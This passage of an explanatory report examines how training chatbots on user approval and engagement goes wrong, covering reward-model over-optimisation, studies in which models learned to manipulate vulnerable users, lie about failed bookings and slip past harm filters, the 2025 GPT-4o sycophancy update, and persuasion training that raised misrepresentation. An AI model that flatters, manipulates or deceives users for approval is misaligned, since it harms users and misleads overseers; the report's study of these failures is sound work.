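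Germano and colleagues use surveys from Italy and the United States as evidence for the model. After Facebook gave more weight to reactions and shares in 2018, people who got political information online became more extreme relative to people who didn't. This fits the model, but both countries also held national elections that year, and the two groups may have reacted to them differently.

The tax would give platforms a new reason to use survey answers or credibility ratings, which it wouldn't cover. If it also covered comments and took half of what each one earned, the 2% loss in Moehring's simulation would still cost Reddit money, but half as much. Bridging wouldn't get the same advantage. Unless the law made an exception, a platform would pay the same tax on each like whether its feed promoted posts liked by both sides or posts that provoke outrage.

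Germano and colleagues suggest that the tax rate could differ between politics and entertainment, but then someone would have to decide which posts are political. Platforms could also avoid the tax by ranking posts on watch time, which the tax would not cover. On X, a tax on likes and shares alone would push the platform away from likes and reposts, which matched people's values, and towards replies, which clashed with them.

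## 2022 to 2026: user approval as a training reward, and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers can ask people whether they approve of an answer, either by paying raters to compare answers or by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Approval seems like a better guide to user welfare than a feed's clicks and replies, because someone has to decide that the answer was good. But the reward model may mispredict approval, and people may approve of answers that don't help them. OpenAI researchers measured the first problem in 2022, and the company encountered the second publicly with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

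### How over-optimisation sets in

Studying over-optimisation with human judges would be expensive because they would have to rate a model's answers repeatedly as optimisation went on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a chatbot against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the chatbot's answers.

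They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's. It is the average logarithm of how many times as likely the optimised answers have become. A KL of 4 means that these answers are typically about 55 times as likely as before (e⁴ ≈ 55).

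If d is the square root of the KL, the gold score R closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The original chatbot's average score is 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The number α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

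For best-of-n sampling, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, which here means choosing from 147 answers. After that, the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Choosing from 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one.

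Reinforcement learning typically needed a larger KL both to improve the chatbot and to over-optimise it. With the values α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, which are also invented, the gold score peaks at 1.08 at a KL of about 20 and falls to 0.47 by a KL of 100.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the results.

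One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored this answer almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold model scored it well below average. With 30,000, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

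In this experiment, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### What later work confirmed and added

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and might have made it worse.

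The 2022 experiments found that more comparisons helped, but they didn't produce a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the KL grow to K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the second term is about 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons, so letting the KL grow beyond 5.3 can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. With a million comparisons, the term is about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%.

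The derivation assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve, which may not hold for real answers. But Aouad and colleagues also tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

These studies all treat a model's judgement as the truth, so they show what happens when a proxy mispredicts approval, but not whether approval is a good training target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton called this the main limitation of their work.

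### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks cost a developer nothing, unlike comparisons by paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) noted that developers were increasingly interested in training models on this feedback, partly because satisfied users use a product more. Meta has trained chatbot characters on engagement itself. Williams and Carroll's team wanted to know what a model would learn from user feedback if some users rewarded answers that harmed them.

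The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played users who talked with it and rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped improving. They built four settings from about 128,000 opening situations.

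| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
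| Politics | A user's question reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. This is plausible for bookings, where users can't see a hidden error, but many real people in therapy would prefer honest advice. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a minority of users who rewarded encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background notes and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the notes no longer described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

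Average approval can hide this behaviour. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of the model's answers. Among the vulnerable 2%, approval is 20% when the model gives honest advice and 90% when it encourages them. Switching to encouragement for that group raises overall approval from 59.2% to 60.6%. This would look like an improvement in an A/B test, and someone reading 100 random conversations would expect to find two bad ones.

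As the first of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without this extra data, the manipulative models often scored normally on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores didn't differ from the original model's.

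The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, and none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained still made the model harmful.

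The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, which could reassure a developer who read it. But such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The study's biggest weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, and nobody knows how many people would reward encouragement to gamble. A commercial chatbot also trains on many kinds of conversation, which may give it less opportunity to specialise in one harmful strategy. The study shows that a small minority of users can be enough to teach a model to manipulate them, but not that any company's chatbot had learned to do so.

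### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The following week OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

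OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave much more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

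An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3 reduces the candid answer's lead by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, from 0.20 to 0.08. Suppose a second change also reduces the lead by 0.12. With either change alone, training still favours the candid answer. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training makes flattery more likely even though the primary signal has not changed.

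OpenAI's checks before the launch included these:

- Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of problems such as maths, coding and chat, "generally looked good".
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

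The A/B test was a weaker check because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were now also part of the training reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have become more useful. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' clicks, but they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The testers' judgement was also largely independent of clicks, but OpenAI had no metric for it.

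OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether some testers' negative impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

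OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had already said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Critics welcomed the detail OpenAI provided but thought the failure was more basic than the company admitted, because sycophancy was one of the most likely results of training on approval and wasn't especially hard to test for. The company had also overruled the people who noticed something wrong. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It defended them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable when code doesn't run,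 but much less so when a user dislikes being told they were unfair to their sister.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment.

### How far a commercial motive is shown

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions revenue, but they establish that OpenAI gave users' positive reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and that the A/B tests measured usage. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported, citing employees, that people in the test had been more likely to return daily to the version that became the April update. If that is right, OpenAI could see that the more sycophantic model did better on a measure of growth.

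OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about how long they stay. It said it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Bing's engineers made the same argument for sessions per user, and OpenAI's argument has the same weakness, because people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

OpenAI didn't sell adverts in ChatGPT at the time, and answering more questions cost it money, so it had less to gain than Facebook from each extra minute of use. But it sold subscriptions, and people who return every day are more likely to pay. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which a company that cared only about usage might not have done, although public ridicule was also bad for business.

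The record shows that OpenAI relied on user approval, and press reports suggest that return visits counted in the update's favour. No published record gives revenue as the reason for adding the thumbs signal or launching the update, so a commercial motive is suspected, and the evidence for it is weaker than the emails about Chrome's address bar.

### Experiments on why people like sycophantic answers

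Restoring the old GPT-4o didn't get rid of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster at fault, but on average the models said 51% of them weren't.

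The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how results differed between the sycophantic version and the other version.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
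|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot called it fair or objective about as often as those who used the other chatbot. So they probably weren't knowingly choosing flattery over honesty, and asking raters to reward objectivity might not help much.

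In the second experiment, however, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked its hostility, and a balanced chatbot might have lost less approval or none. The conflicts were also real and no outsider had judged them, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The first experiment avoids this problem because it used disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and people still rated the flattering answer higher. The study also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

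### What Claude's users rated highly

Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern among real users of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show whether the person was harmed.

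Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what users already thought, such as that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them, and rarely by making things up.

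In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people. Paid raters wouldn't necessarily fix this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

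People who give a thumbs up or down aren't a random sample of users, and those who seek validation may rate more generously. Some people may also want to defer to a chatbot, as others defer to a doctor. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the increase came from a change in the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback.

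Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is judging an answer immediately after reading it, and that retention targets and usage-based pricing make this worse. They offer no internal records showing that such targets shaped a particular model. They would rather measure later outcomes, such as whether people regret what they did or make progress towards their goals.

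The Claude conversations suggest that later measurements would catch some kinds of harm better than others. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". A survey a week later would probably have picked up their regret. But most of the users who had acted on a false belief that Claude confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, still held the belief when they returned to the conversation. They would presumably have told a survey that they were satisfied.

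## 2023 to 2026: chatbots trained to raise engagement and sales

Users rate only a few of a chatbot's answers, but a developer can see in every conversation whether the user sent another message. The developer can use this as a reward signal, much as YouTube used watch time as a ranking signal. Chai Research tried this in 2023 on its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Meta later built a larger system with a similar aim for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

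### Chai's reward for another message

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They used novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They assumed that people answer the replies they find interesting. In the simplest version, the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure and every earlier one as a success, and they trained a small reward model to predict whether a reply would succeed. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

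In A/B tests, conversations were about 50% longer with a reward model trained on 24 million examples, plus some tuning, than without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length.

Chai's app also has a button for getting a different reply, and the researchers tried treating each press as a failure. They compared three reward models over 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

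| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Use of the retry button | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first reward model beat the second on conversation length and retries, but the second kept about twice as many extra users. Chai normally ran the 30-day test only on a reward model that had lengthened conversations more than the previous best, so under that procedure it would probably have rejected the second model without measuring retention. The difference may arise because a reply that ends in a question or a cliffhanger can draw one more message from someone who is already losing interest, but the experiment didn't test this.

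*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar conflict in data from Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft used to run. People whose conversations with Zo were very long tended to have fewer of them. This correlation doesn't show that long conversations drove anyone away.

Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the overall metric "that commercial entities will often aim to optimise". They reason that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. But a user who returns out of habit or loneliness raises retention just as much. The app also asked for star ratings, 84% of which were the maximum of four stars, but the 30-day comparison did not include them.

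### How Meta trained its characters

Meta lets people create and share AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of the chatbot behind these characters, starting from its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Meta launched the product in July 2024, after seven versions, and tested eight more by April 2025.

The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. Nobody can calculate directly how a small change to a chatbot's parameters will affect how often people return, so the team trained reward models to stand in for engagement and repeated the following cycle:

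1. Meta collects conversations from the live product, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Paid annotators read a character's description and a conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies.
3. Preference models learn to predict the annotators' choices. Smaller models learn from users' behaviour to predict whether someone will continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
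4. Chatbots write several replies to each sampled conversation. Meta keeps the highest-scoring reply if it passes a threshold, and trains the next version to imitate the replies it has kept. This step is called rejection sampling.
5. Reinforcement learning pushes the new version further towards replies that a preference model scores highly.
6. If the new version passes its offline checks, Meta typically gives it to 10% of users for seven days and compares them with another 10% who have the current version. Conversations with the version it deploys supply the data for the next cycle.

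Meta monitors predictions of users' behaviour in its offline checks but uses them in training only in the fourth step. Nie and colleagues found them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a chatbot trained on that signal could learn to flatter. The team compared this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions that might have led to better answers.

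Annotators' choices are less noisy and easier to control. But the annotators were also judging how engaging a reply was, so using their choices made the proxy for engagement more accurate without changing the goal.

### Eight public versions and one failure

Meta's A/B tests used two metrics, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at all, which an appendix suggests Meta measured by counting the messages they sent. If users were active on 10% of days and those who engaged sent 20 messages in the week, the gains from version 14 would raise these figures to about 10.9% and 22 messages.

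Depth can be misleading by itself. If 50 people send two messages each and another 50 send 38 each, the average is 20. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 26, although nobody is sending more messages. Meta would notice the loss in its figure for breadth.

The table gives the results for the eight versions after the launch. The win rate is how often a preference model favoured the new version's reply over the previous version's to the same message. Internal conversations come from people Meta asked to try the characters, including contractors and its own researchers.

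| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
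| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both metrics, according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although they write that seven did. Each metric improved in seven versions, but version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. Some gains came from changes other than better wording. In version 10, for example, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, which the team considered the main reason breadth rose.

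Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations, but it didn't increase engagement. On internal conversations, the preference model favoured the older version. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model couldn't judge reliably. This is over-optimisation, as in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, except that the measure of success was real engagement instead of their gold score. The fall in depth barely exceeded its 2.7-point margin of error, so the stronger evidence of failure is that engagement didn't rise despite the high win rate.

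Meta had tried to guard against this with a second preference model, which compared two replies side by side, but that model also favoured version 12, 66.8% of the time. Both models had learned from the same kind of annotator choices, which may be why they made the same mistake.

After this failure, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The team's other warning sign, a large gap between the two win rates, fits the results better, since the gap was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other. But with only one failure, Meta can't know how well either rule will work in future.

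Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove a chatbot's bad habit. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of the conversations it was continuing.

### What Meta measured about its users

Nie and colleagues tracked more than engagement. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals also became less common. The characters lost some other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the original Llama model. Meta also ran safety classifiers and had people try to provoke harmful replies before each release, but the paper doesn't report how often unsafe replies reached users.

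None of these figures measures whether users were better off. The paper describes the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but it includes no survey asking users whether they were glad they had spent time with a character. It also does not measure loneliness or dependence, or give separate results for teenagers or heavy users.

Some of Meta's quality checks could favour sycophancy. The team wanted replies to be positive, cooperative and free of preaching, and a reply that cheerfully supports someone's plan to cut off their family would pass all three checks. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% by version 8.

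Meta noticed the problem with version 12 because engagement stopped rising. A version that raised engagement by making people dependent on it would have counted as a success in the A/B test. A seven-day test could also miss the kind of difference Chai found after 30 days.

Most users who come back may well be enjoying the characters as entertainment, like readers of a novel they can't put down. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, both valuable and merely moreish content lengthen visits, and Meta's two metrics don't distinguish between the two. The paper is clear evidence that Meta trained its characters for engagement, but it doesn't establish a commercial distortion, because it gives no revenue figures and no evidence of harm or benefit to users.

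The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it every day. In that study, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

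### Training on simulated customers and voters

Companies may also want chatbots that write persuasive adverts, and politicians may want ones that win votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to compete for sales or votes. They used two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters.

The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who each chose between them. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the simulated people chose. A second method, text feedback,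 also trained it to predict what each of them thought of the two messages.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new sources for each task. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as misrepresenting a product or adding figures that weren't in the source. The table gives some of the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Original model | Trained model |
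|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The simulated audience had no way to penalize these inventions. A real customer can return a misdescribed product and leave a bad review, but the simulated shopper saw only the pitches, so a made-up feature could win a sale.

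Simulated audiences preferred the trained versions of both models under both training methods, though Qwen's gains in sales were close to zero. The average rate of four of the five problems that El and Zou checked rose in both models. The exception was added figures in social media posts, which became more common with Qwen and less common with Llama.

The increases look more dramatic as percentages than as counts. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, a substantial change from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. But the reported 14% rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches is only about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of those checks found the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training.

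The paper's abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share from one model, Llama, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from another, Qwen. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in vote share with the training method that produced that rise.

The definition of disinformation was also narrow. GPT-4o checked only for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would have missed false statements without numbers. A separate check counted populist phrases such as "fight for the people", which aren't necessarily deceptive.

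The simulated people had short biographies, and the examples in the paper include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but added figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

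They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make pitches more persuasive to humans. It is somewhat weaker than the statistical test suggests, because the researchers treated every choice as independent although only 38 people took part, each judging about 25 pairs of pitches. Participants saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't punish false claims either, and the researchers didn't examine whether the misleading pitches were the ones that won.

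The study did not include a comparison model trained on randomly picked messages, so it is unclear how much of the increase in bad behaviour came from rewarding persuasion and how much from the extra training itself. El and Zou have shown that deception can increase when a reward measures only persuasion, but not how much it would increase in a real market.

### OpenAI's policy and its growth target

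El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe but allowed training for sales and social media likes. The company has publicly rejected the pursuit of attention for its own chatbot.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, says the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. That day OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It argued that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing. This argument is more plausible for a subscription than for a feed funded by adverts, since a subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes pays as much as one who chats all evening.

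But OpenAI still tracks return visits, so in Meta's terms it rejected depth as a measure of success but kept something close to breadth.

Two months later, in October, ChatGPT head Nick Turley told employees that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer also reports that ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Gizmodo, executives had declared a "code orange" over competition and said that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some safety restrictions, give its chatbots more "personality" and allow erotica for verified adults.

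A company can reach such a target without attracting new users. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot an average of three days a week, so about 43 million use it on any given day. If the average rises to 3.15 days, the number of daily users rises by 5%. The increase would be the same whether people came back more often because the answers had improved or because the chatbot had become more flattering.

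The target gave staff a reason to favour changes that bring people back, though it doesn't contradict what OpenAI wrote in August. The reported remark about the safer chatbot suggests that executives saw some tension between safety and growth. But these reports don't show that OpenAI used daily visits as a training reward, or that it relaxed its restrictions to meet the target. It may have relaxed them because it thought they were too strict for adults. The New York Times notes that OpenAI hired many people from technology companies that try to keep users on their screens, but their previous jobs are weak evidence of what they do now.

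In December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that he delayed other projects, including the company's advertising plans. This put the product ahead of a new source of income, though a company worried about losing users to competitors also has a commercial reason to do that. To judge whether OpenAI's practice matches its policy, outsiders would need to know which metrics it uses to decide whether to launch a new version, and what it does with a version that helps people finish sooner but brings them back less often.

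## 2026: advertising in chatbots and assistants that shop

After a short delay, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. An extra message from a free user, which had only cost OpenAI money at the time of the GPT-4o update, was now also a chance to show an advert.

### Who sees the adverts, and what they earn

OpenAI's test of adverts in ChatGPT covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans had no adverts. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the Free plan could turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI said it wouldn't show adverts to anyone it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive topics such as health and politics.

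Adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers with a "Sponsored" label, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026) summarises a test in which *WIRED* asked ChatGPT 500 questions. Adverts followed about 20% of questions in new conversations, most often those about travel. When a question named a brand, the advert was sometimes for a direct competitor. In September OpenAI added a format called Sponsored Agents. According to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, people who click on such an advert can chat with a bot that answers from material the brand has chosen.

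OpenAI first charged advertisers each time it showed an advert. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* reported a price of $60 per thousand impressions and a minimum commitment of $200,000 for some advertisers. In May, OpenAI let businesses buy adverts without a salesperson and pay by the click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $60 per thousand, OpenAI earns 6 cents per impression. To earn as much from clicks at $3 to $5 each, it would need clicks on 1.2% to 2% of impressions.

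Advertisers can also ask OpenAI to find people likely to buy something. By the end of August most campaigns aimed for clicks or outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This gives OpenAI a reason to show adverts that interest people, but an advert can interest people without benefiting them, as the toenail-fungus pictures did.

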